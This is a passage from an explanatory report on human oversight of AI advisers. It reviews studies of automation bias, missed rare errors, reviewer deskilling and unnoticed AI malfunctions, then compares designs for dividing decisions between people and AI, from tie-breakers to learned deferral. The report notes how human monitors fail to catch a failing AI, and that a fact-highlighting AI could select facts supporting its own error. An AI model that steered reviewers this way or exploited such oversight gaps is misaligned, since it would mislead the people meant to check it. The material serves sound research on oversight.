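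Participants who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity, but this knowledge did not affect their criterion. The participants were members of the public, so these results are weak evidence about professionals. If a parole board shifted in the same way, it would need less evidence to call a prisoner dangerous, so it would hold more harmless people and release fewer dangerous ones. Its overall accuracy might stay the same.

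### When review helps and when it hurts

The broadest evidence on human-AI teams comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the teams did better than the human alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The human made the final choice in more than 95% of the arrangements. Berger and colleagues later re-examined this meta-analysis for the effect of feedback.

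The average combines two opposite results. The human-AI team beat both the human and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI advice |
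|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the human and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People judging birds came close to that maximum, while those judging reviews would have been more accurate if they had accepted every AI recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer. This is plausible, because someone who knows birds can see when the AI has named the wrong one.

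Teams lost accuracy when the AI adviser was more accurate than its user, which counts against having humans review strong advice. However, results varied widely, and many participants were crowdworkers or students doing short tasks. An experienced surgeon may add something they could not. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, so a better display alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

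### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers often fail by trusting themselves too much. In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, the AI disagreed with a person's own answer in about a third of cases. In those cases, people kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people distinguished wrong advice from right, of only about 0.4.

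In every 100 cases, people and the AI disagreed in about 34. The AI was right in about 21 of those and wrong in 13. People ended up with the right answer in about 17 or 18 of the 34, and would have had 21 if they had always switched to the AI's answer. Their resistance looked like good judgment when the AI was wrong, but overall it led to more wrong answers than it prevented.

People may still want the right to override an algorithm. In an experiment that Sele and Chugunova (2024) describe in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, predicted other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. They could use an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The two estimates were almost identical, and the students knew both sources were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged,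 they chose the model 66% of the time. Being allowed to adjust it raised this by seven percentage points, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate.

The students were also less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes. An organisation that relies on human review as its last safeguard against disaster needs reviewers to do the opposite. The higher uptake brought no benefit here, because the human estimates were just as good. Higher uptake could justify some loss of accuracy where people would otherwise refuse a much better adviser.

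### When the AI adviser starts to fail

An AI adviser that has worked well for months can stop working, for instance after a change of scanner. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help, and told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first ten cases, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

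Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. They would have done better in the first ten by accepting all of the system's recommendations. Every recommendation in the last ten was wrong, and participants accepted 42% of them. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. Even when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 37.5% reported the decline.

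Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, a common remedy for over-reliance, but this did not help. In the last ten cases, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, but they became less confident in them.

Participants may have been misled by how often they disagreed with the AI. Someone who is right 80% of the time would disagree with a 90% accurate AI in 26% of cases. That rises to 80% if the AI is always wrong. Such a jump means that either the person or the AI is doing badly, but it doesn't show which. Participants who believed the AI was 96% accurate had some reason to blame themselves. Mixing in a few recordings with known diagnoses could have shown them whether they or the AI was at fault.

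The experiment has limits. Final-year medical students made up 37.5% of the sample, and fewer than a quarter were experienced physicians. The system failed abruptly, whereas a real one might fail more slowly, which would give reviewers more time but make the change harder to notice. In the last ten cases, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so the effects of this mismatch and the system's failure cannot be separated. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers watch for malfunctions across many patients instead of leaving this to the treating physician. A hospital with 40 cases a year would need to pool its results with other hospitals to do this.

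### Whether training helps

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested whether future army officers show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, a US military academy, with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

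In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the gap. The gap could also arise because cadets are more reluctant to change their minds. Across the whole experiment, they changed their answers after 14% of suggestions, compared with 23% for the public. Cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. The adjusted estimates allow for practice scores, but five rounds are too few to measure skill well.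 The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the experiment did not randomly assign people to military training.

Training did not seem to reduce the opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI advice. Cadets did this in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. This comparison is shaky because the number of trials matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

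### Why rare mistakes are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. This *prevalence effect* is well known from research on visual search, including work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), and affects radiologists and airport baggage screeners. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

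An AI adviser's mistakes are also rare. A surgical team that handles 15 cases a year with an adviser that is wrong 2% of the time will encounter about one mistake every three years. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Some of this is sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the criterion that produces the best results on average. If costs are measured as harm beyond that of the right choice, a reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least β times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right:

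β = (share of advice that is right ÷ share that is wrong) × (cost of a mistaken override ÷ cost of a missed error)

The table applies this rule to a reviewer with the same sensitivity (2.05) as the one in the veto example, assuming both kinds of error are equally bad.

| AI's error rate | β | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Errors per 100 cases after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
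| 10% | 9 | 48% | 1.8% | 6.8 |
| 5% | 19 | 34% | 0.7% | 3.9 |
| 2% | 49 | 19% | 0.2% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 99 | 11% | 0.1% | 0.9 |

At a 10% error rate, the best this reviewer can do is miss 52% of the mistakes, about the same share as the students missed, so the students' misses were not necessarily careless. The table shows that a better AI adviser is still safer overall, although its remaining mistakes are harder to catch. When its error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the share of mistakes the reviewer catches falls from 48% to 11%, but the errors left after review fall from 6.8 to 0.9 per 100 cases. Review prevents about a third of all errors in the first row and only 6% in the last.

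The prevalence effect is more harmful when a missed error is much worse than a mistaken override. Suppose a parole board reviews recommended releases, of which 2% are wrong, and considers releasing a dangerous prisoner nine times as bad as holding a harmless one. Then β is 5.4, compared with 49 if the two mistakes were equally bad, and a board with this sensitivity should block 58% of the dangerous releases and 3% of the harmless ones. If years of good advice have made the board so reluctant to override that it blocks only 19% of the dangerous releases, it is overriding less often than it should, given how bad it considers each mistake.

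Adding reviewers may not help. When most individuals miss a rare target, a majority vote misses it even more often. If each of three reviewers independently has probability *p* of catching an error, the majority catches it with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. Three board members who each catch 19% of wrong recommendations would catch about 10% by majority vote. In the cell experiment, a majority of seven also missed more cancerous cells than the average student when 10% of cells were cancerous.

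Epping and colleagues also tested remedies with 290 people who label medical images in online contests. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. The contests also included images with known answers, and people received feedback on those. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled set. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. A hospital could do the same by adding past cases where the AI is known to have been wrong to its surgeons' reviews. This would mainly make surgeons more willing to override the AI, so it is useful only where they override it too rarely.

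Asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers worked better. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, the combined yes-or-no votes of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When people gave probabilities, and the researchers corrected these using the images with known answers, the group missed about 9% and raised false alarms on about 3% of the harmless cells. The correction requires enough cases with known answers to estimate how far off people's probabilities are, and a hospital would probably have to collect these cases from other hospitals.

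### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer's ability to spot AI mistakes may also decline with time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation deprives operators of the practice that keeps them skilled, yet they must still take over when it fails.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help detect growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%)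 before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so three months seems a short time to lose the skill itself. The researchers suggest in Scientific American that continuous exposure to such AI tools can make doctors less motivated and focused. The fall may also have other causes. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and those who had a colonoscopy without the AI may have differed between the two periods. The fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, but chance alone could produce that pattern, because unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average.

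Later studies are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
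| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the AI in other procedures when their unaided results fell. Any loss may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian study is too small to rule out a modest lasting loss, and it counted growths by size, whereas the Polish study counted confirmed adenomas. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that training with AI improved new doctors' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review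 of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

Doctors perform colonoscopies often, so they can regain their skill quickly. A surgeon who sees a rare tumour a few times a year has much less chance to do so, and one who has always had an AI adviser may never learn to judge it independently. Recording a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation would keep people in practice, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, although it did not improve accuracy in their experiment.

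### Whether the experiments were fair to reviewers

Much of this evidence treats people as poor decision-makers if they follow wrong advice or reject right advice. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, object that many experiments don't give participants the information they need to decide well. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best choice in at least one version of the experiment.

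In one study, people use an AI's predictions of delays to decide whether to book flights. Under one scoring rule, a participant should book if the chance of a delay is below 36%. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay. If 10% of all flights are late, this one has a 31% chance of being late, so the participant should ignore the warning and book. If 30% are late, the chance is 63%, and the participant should heed the warning. Someone who knows only that the AI is 80% accurate can't tell which choice is right. Researchers who count every departure from correct advice as a human failing would be blaming participants for lacking information the researchers didn't give them.

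The objection applies to part of Schlicker and colleagues' experiment. A participant who is right 80% of the time, and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, should expect the AI to be right in 86% of their disagreements. Participants could reasonably follow the AI until they had good evidence that its stated accuracy no longer held. A hospital can put its doctors in the same position if it passes on a supplier's accuracy figure without checking it against local cases.

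Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can still show whether AI advice makes decisions more or less accurate. A missed error does a patient the same harm whether the surgeon was careless or uninformed, but the cause matters when an organisation decides how to respond. Training in scepticism will not help a parole board that knows only its AI adviser's overall accuracy. The board needs to know how often the adviser is wrong about particular kinds of prisoner, such as those with long records, so that it can override on less evidence where mistakes are more common.

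## Ways of dividing a decision between a human and an AI

When one person can veto an AI's recommendation, that person has to judge both the case and the AI's advice, and most people are poor at judging the advice. An organisation can instead use a procedure that depends less on anyone spotting a wrong recommendation. Researchers have developed several such procedures, mostly on tasks with thousands of past cases, but a hospital that performs an operation 40 times a year needs one that works with far fewer cases.

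### Learning whom to trust from past cases

In *learned deferral*, a small model called a *router* learns from past cases who should decide a new one. For each new case, it scores the AI and each available human, and whoever scores highest decides.

DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, measure how badly a router chooses with the *deferral loss*. For a choice between an AI and one surgeon, the loss on a single case is

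loss = *c*(AI) × [router picks the AI] + *c*(surgeon) × [router picks the surgeon]

Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if not, and *c* is the cost of that choice. In the simplest version, the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also includes the expert's time in the cost, which becomes α × [expert is wrong] + β. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the cost is 0.1 when a surgeon is right and 1 when the surgeon is wrong.

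Computers struggle to minimise this loss directly. Training normally adjusts a model's internal numbers slightly, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Here a slight adjustment usually has no effect, because the router still picks the same side, and then the loss jumps when the choice flips. Developers therefore train the router on a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. If *s* is the router's score for each side, one common surrogate is

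(1 − *c*(AI)) × ln(1 + e^(*s*(surgeon) − *s*(AI))) + (1 − *c*(surgeon)) × ln(1 + e^(*s*(AI) − *s*(surgeon)))

When only the surgeon was right, the first half disappears and the second half shrinks as the surgeon's score rises above the AI's. When both were wrong, both halves disappear and the router learns nothing. When both were right, the two halves pull in opposite directions, which only keeps the scores close together. The router therefore learns whom to prefer almost entirely from cases in which exactly one side was right. If the AI and the surgeons disagree in 10% of 40 yearly cases, the router gets about four useful cases a year.

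A good surrogate is *consistent*, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains as a guarantee that reducing the surrogate's avoidable error also reduces the avoidable error in the deferral loss. However, the formal definition in *Who Should Predict?* (2023) concerns the best of all possible routers, so consistency gives little assurance to a hospital that has to fit a router to a few dozen patients.

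A person's accuracy can differ only slightly between types of case. In a test by Mozannar and Sontag, a simulated typical person labelling small photographs was right 91.0% of the time on cats and 97.8% on horses. Detecting a gap of that size reliably takes roughly 180 pictures of each animal. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) used the same collection of photographs to train routers on between 2,000 and 50,000 human labels, and the routers' accuracy fell substantially when they had fewer labels. A method that needs no router training used 1,500 labels, up to 91.3% fewer than a learned router needed to match it, which implies up to about 17,000 labels for the learned router.

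Some of this demand is avoidable. Standard training requires every expert's answer on every training case, but DeSalvo and colleagues matched its accuracy with less than 40% of those answers by consulting at most one expert per case. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) trains one model on many experts and then describes each expert with a handful of past answers. A few dozen decisions could be enough to describe a new surgeon, but the method also needs many cases with known answers, which aren't available for a rare tumour.

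### Splitting cases by the AI's confidence

Chow's rule, which lets the AI decide the cases in which it is confident, is simpler because it needs only two cut-offs. However, it ignores how people's accuracy may depend on what the AI tells them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised 2026) measures this effect and uses it to divide the cases.

Their central quantity is *V*(*x*), the probability that a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly after seeing a calibrated AI assessment that the answer is yes with probability *x*. Simply following the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If accuracy is the goal, the AI should decide whenever

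*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and the human should decide otherwise. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. Automation raises accuracy in this model only because real people fail to do that.

The shape of *V* also determines how much to tell the human. Suppose the AI gives one case a probability of 0.4 and another 0.6. A designer could report those figures or report 0.5 for both. If *V* is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, average accuracy is at least as high with the separate figures. *V* could curve the other way if precise advice made people stop investigating. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI arrived at it. If so, a designer can measure *V* once and predict the accuracy of untested arrangements.

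Agarwal and colleagues tested the approach on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements written from Wikipedia, with an assessment from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Overall, they were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but their relative accuracy varied greatly between cases. When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI.

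The main cause was participants' overconfidence in their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's evidence would have added only 0.1. An earlier study of professional radiologists found the reverse, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its surgeons make the same mistakes as the public.

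In September 2024, another 2,000 people tried five arrangements, judging eight statements under each. The predictions come from the first stage.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; humans decide the rest and see its assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; humans decide the rest without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
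| Humans decide everything and see a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Humans decide everything and see the exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Humans decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best arrangement was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than humans who made every decision with its help. The difference between the top two rows could be due to chance. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from dividing the cases, and an uncertain assessment from the AI added almost nothing to what people could find out for themselves. Even the best possible formula for combining each person's answer with the AI's would have reached only 75.3% accuracy.

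Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, on a random 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Humans decide everything and see its assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best split | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that humans decide in the best split | 45.5% | 13.9% |

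Giving humans the final say on every statement slightly improved accuracy with the older model but lowered it by more than three points with the newer one. With the newer model, even the best split between human and AI was less than half a point more accurate than full automation. That split gave humans about one case in seven, mostly near the cut-offs, where they were barely better than the AI.

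That small advantage may not be real. Nobody tested people with the newer model, so the estimate reuses the *V* measured with GPT-4o. People could often settle statements that GPT-4o had low confidence in by searching the web. Sol had already searched, so the statements it still had low confidence in are probably harder for people too. Faulty answer keys also make the accuracy figures less reliable. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels.

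A surgeon who can examine the patient has more to add than a member of the public with a search engine, so the human share could be much larger in medicine, but it is hard to measure. Estimating human accuracy to within about five points takes roughly 400 judgments at each level of AI confidence. For three levels, that is 1,200 judgments, which would take the hospital 30 years. The hospital could instead set the confidence cut-off in advance, based on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, and check only the cases above it. If the AI is right in 29 of those cases in a row, the hospital can rule out an error rate above 10% for them. After 59 in a row, it can rule out an error rate above 5%.

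### A second human as tie-breaker

*Beyond AI advice* proposes a design that needs no cut-off. A human and the AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human who has not seen the AI's advice decides. Each final answer is therefore one that at least one person reached unaided.

If each human is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and all three make their errors independently, then

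accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The product *h* × *a* is the probability that the first human and the AI are both right. The other two terms give the probability that they disagree and the second human settles the disagreement correctly. With human accuracy of 0.80 and AI accuracy of 0.90, the result is 0.720 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928, better than either alone. With 0.70 and 0.95, it is 0.665 + 0.0245 + 0.1995 = 0.889, six points worse than the AI alone, because the two humans can outvote the AI when it is right and they are both wrong.

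Rearranging the formula gives a simple test. The design beats the AI alone only if

*a* ÷ (1 − *a*) < [*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)]²

In other words, the AI's odds of being right must be lower than the square of the human's odds. Humans who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so the limit is 16 to 1, or an AI accuracy of about 94%. For humans who are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 84%.

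In practice, human and AI errors are not fully independent. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, the tie-breaker was right in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where the AI was wrong. The two figures would be similar if the judgments were independent. Cases that mislead an AI evidently tend to mislead people too, perhaps because the scan is blurred or the file is incomplete.

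The tie-breaker design was still more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points on average. These results were calculated by recombining decisions people had already made, so they don't show whether the procedure would work in a busy clinic. The design did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations on the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people did barely better than chance.

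It required a second human in roughly 20% to 49% of cases. That adds a lot of work in mass screening, but the extra work is small compared with the harm of a mistaken operation. A department can also reserve its best surgeon for the second opinion. If a junior surgeon is right 75% of the time, and both the AI and a senior surgeon are right 90% of the time, the formula gives 94.5%, and the senior surgeon sees only the 30% of cases where the other two disagree. The design needs no training data, but the hospital needs some idea of how accurate the surgeons and the AI are to know whether the AI should decide alone. A hospital with only one surgeon who knows the tumour could ask a surgeon elsewhere, who is also less likely to make the same mistakes as the first surgeon than a colleague trained in the same department would be.

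### Letting the AI narrow the options

When there are more than two options, an AI can remove the worst and leave a human to choose among the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tried this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) with 1,600 people who each played ten rounds of a firefighting game. The forest was a grid of 100 squares, and on each turn the player chose one burning square to put out.

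The AI scored every burning square from 0 to 1, and players could choose only squares whose scores fell within a margin ε of the best. The AI in effect plays alone at ε = 0, and the player can choose any burning square at ε = 1. Players did best with a margin of around 0.1, losing about 30% less forest than people who chose freely and 2.3% less than the AI alone.

This design succeeded where a veto often fails, probably because players never had to decide whether the AI was wrong. They chose only among moves it rated almost equally, so their knowledge could help and their mistakes did little damage. The narrowest margin is the same as the AI playing alone and the widest is the same as the human playing alone, so the best margin can't be worse on average than either.

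To find that margin, the researchers collected 400 games for each setting they tried, but a surgeon cannot repeat the same case to collect such data. A hospital could choose a margin by judgment, but it would then lose the guarantee. Narrowing the options also prevents the surgeon from choosing anything the AI has excluded. If the AI excludes waiting because the file omits a scan due next week, a surgeon who knows about the scan still cannot choose to wait. Letting the surgeon restore an excluded option would solve this, but the surgeon would again have to judge the AI's advice. The players had little to lose from such exclusions, because the AI was much better at the game than they were and each wrong move lost only a few trees in the game.

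### Telling the human less

Some organisations must leave every decision to a human, often for legal reasons. They can still choose what the AI tells that person, and less information sometimes produces better decisions. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve or refuse simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI output, some saw the AI's estimated probability of repayment, and others learned only whether that probability was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

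Specialists who saw the yes-or-no signal at 50% were four points more accurate than those who saw the exact probability, and six points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the probability. A vaguer signal can help when an officer underrates the AI. Such an officer might refuse a doubtful-looking applicant when told the chance of repayment is 60%, but approve the same applicant when told only that it is above 50%, because applicants in that group may average 75%.

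The cut-off has to reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. Dreyfuss and Hoong paid the same for every correct answer, so someone relying only on the AI should switch from refusing to approving at 50%. In the tumour example, the equivalent is 20%. Neither calculation requires any data about the human. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a separate cut-off for each specialist could add a further 2.5 points, but that requires a record of each person's past decisions.

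This experiment especially favours a coarse signal because the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI lacked. A surgeon with new evidence would want to know whether the AI's estimate was 21% or 90%, and "above 20%" doesn't distinguish between them. In the fact-checking experiment, where people could look things up, a three-level signal did about as well as the exact assessment. Coarse advice is therefore most useful when the human must decide but has little to add.

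An AI can also point to the facts that matter most without recommending a decision. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that selects a few items from a long file. If the algorithm copies the items exactly, a reader who doesn't trust it can still trust each item, though the selection may be misleading. A written summary may also contain mistakes.

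A simulation tested this with survey data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. For simulated readers who took the facts at face value, ten well-chosen facts led to a lower loss than all 43. But no people took part, and the algorithm had access to everything about each home, including its price. An AI adviser on a tumour or a company would have to choose facts using its own estimate of the answer, and if that estimate was wrong, it could highlight the facts that support the error.

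Readers may also draw conclusions from what is missing. If a parole file highlights no violent incident, one board member may reasonably infer that there was none, while another may not consider the omission. Guo and Spiess show that a rule for choosing which facts to highlight can be arbitrarily bad for readers who don't make such inferences if it was designed for readers who do. They recommend designing the rule for readers who take the facts at face value, which also makes it much easier to compute.

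### Giving the advice partial weight

Some decisions are a matter of degree, such as how much of a company to buy. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes blending the AI's recommendation with that of an established method:

final amount = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × established method's recommendation

If the AI recommends putting 10% of a pension fund into a company, the committee's usual method suggests 2%, and the AI's recommendation has a weight (α) of 0.25, the fund invests the weighted average, 4%. The organisation changes α as evidence arrives. In Dixon's scheme, α falls when the possible losses are large and beliefs about market conditions are uncertain or changing abruptly. The scheme keeps the AI's stated confidence separate from its tested reliability, so an adviser cannot gain influence by sounding more certain.

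A fund could start with a much simpler version. Suppose its committee thinks the AI is equally likely to be good, meaning that 80% of its forecasts are right, or no better than a coin toss. The committee sets α to the probability that the AI is good, which starts at 0.5. After ten forecasts, Bayes' rule raises α to 0.87 if eight were right, or lowers it to 0.10 if only five were. The fund might buy a company only every three years, but it can ask the AI for yes-or-no forecasts about ten companies' sales and check them within a year. The committee can learn something about the AI's skill from these, although forecasting sales is not the same as judging a purchase.

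Dixon compared the full adaptive scheme with five simpler policies in simulated markets. The adaptive scheme scored highest when the AI was good, improving or fragile. Part of its lead arises because it is built to maximise organisational benefit, which was also the measure used for scoring. When the AI was persistently poor, the best policy was plain shrinkage, which immediately pulls every recommendation towards the established method. A committee with little data doesn't yet know which kind of AI it has, so it should probably begin with shrinkage.

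Partial weight makes less sense for an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to operate, but the surgeon can still blend the AI's probability estimate with their own. If the surgeon puts the chance of spread at 10%, the AI puts it at 40% and each gets equal weight, the blend is 25%, which is above the 20% threshold for operating.

### How many past cases each design needs

The table ranks the designs from least to most demanding. Some figures are the amounts researchers used, and a careful designer might manage with less.

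| Design | Past cases needed | Usable with a few dozen? |
|---|---|---|
| Second human as tie-breaker | None to run it, though rough accuracy figures help | Yes |
| Coarse advice with a cut-off set by costs | None about the human | Yes, if the AI's probabilities are calibrated |
| Partial weight | None to start, and about ten checkable forecasts to adjust it | Yes, mainly for choices of degree |
| Split by AI confidence, cut-off fixed in advance | 29 to 59 confident cases without an error | Just about |
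| Split by AI confidence, cut-offs fitted to human accuracy | About 1,200 human judgments | No |
| Highlighted facts | About 1,500 files in the housing simulation | Not without data from similar cases |
| Option narrowing | 400 games per setting, 16,000 in all | No |
| Learned deferral | About 17,000 human labels in one comparison | No |

The designs at the top of the table need few cases because someone supplies the rule instead of fitting it to data. The tie-breaker design follows the majority of separate judgments, and coarse advice sets its cut-off according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. Because neither rule is fitted to data, a poor one will go unnoticed for years. The hospital should therefore check the least certain assumption first. For coarse advice, this is that the AI is well calibrated, and for the tie-breaker, it is that the AI is not already so accurate that outvoting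 it would fail to improve decisions.

For two competent surgeons with 40 cases a year, the tie-breaker is the best place to start unless there is good evidence that the AI is far more accurate than they are. An investment committee can use partial weight when it can vary the size of its stake, and a tie-breaker when a purchase is all or nothing. A parole board that makes 90 decisions a month could collect 1,200 judgments in just over a year to fit its own cut-offs, but it would have no outcomes for the prisoners it did not release.

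The tie-breaker design also produces the records that more demanding designs need. Each case produces an unaided human judgment and an AI judgment, and each disagreement adds a second human judgment. If hospitals pool these records and add the outcomes they can observe, they could later let the AI decide the kinds of cases in which humans rarely improve on its judgment.

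## How the final say affects effort, blame and legitimacy

The designs in the last section treat the skill of the human and the AI as fixed, but the choice of who decides can change how people behave. A surgeon who knows that the AI's answer will stand may look less closely at the scan, and one who expects to be sued for disagreeing with the AI may stop disagreeing. A prisoner may reject an AI's ruling as illegitimate, even if it is more accurate than the parole board's.

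### Effort

In the model of Athey and colleagues, a human can work harder when he or she has the final say. Suppose a pension fund is looking for a company to buy. With probability *E*, its AI finds the best option for the fund. With probability *e*, a human finds the option he or she likes best, and a higher *e* takes more effort. The human's preferences differ somewhat from the fund's interests.

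| Option chosen | Value to the fund | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's favourite | *B* | β × *b* |
| The human's favourite | α × *B* | *b* |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The closer α and β are to 1, the more the two sides' interests overlap. Whoever has the final say picks their own favourite if they have found it, and otherwise takes the other side's suggestion. The fund's average payoff is therefore

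human decides: *e* × α × *B* + (1 − *e*) × *E* × *B*

AI decides: *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*

Suppose effort costs the human *e*²/2, so each further unit of effort costs *e*. A self-interested human works up to the point where that cost equals the benefit, which economists call the first-order condition:

human decides: *e* = (1 − β × *E*) × *b*

AI decides: *e* = (1 − *E*) × *b*

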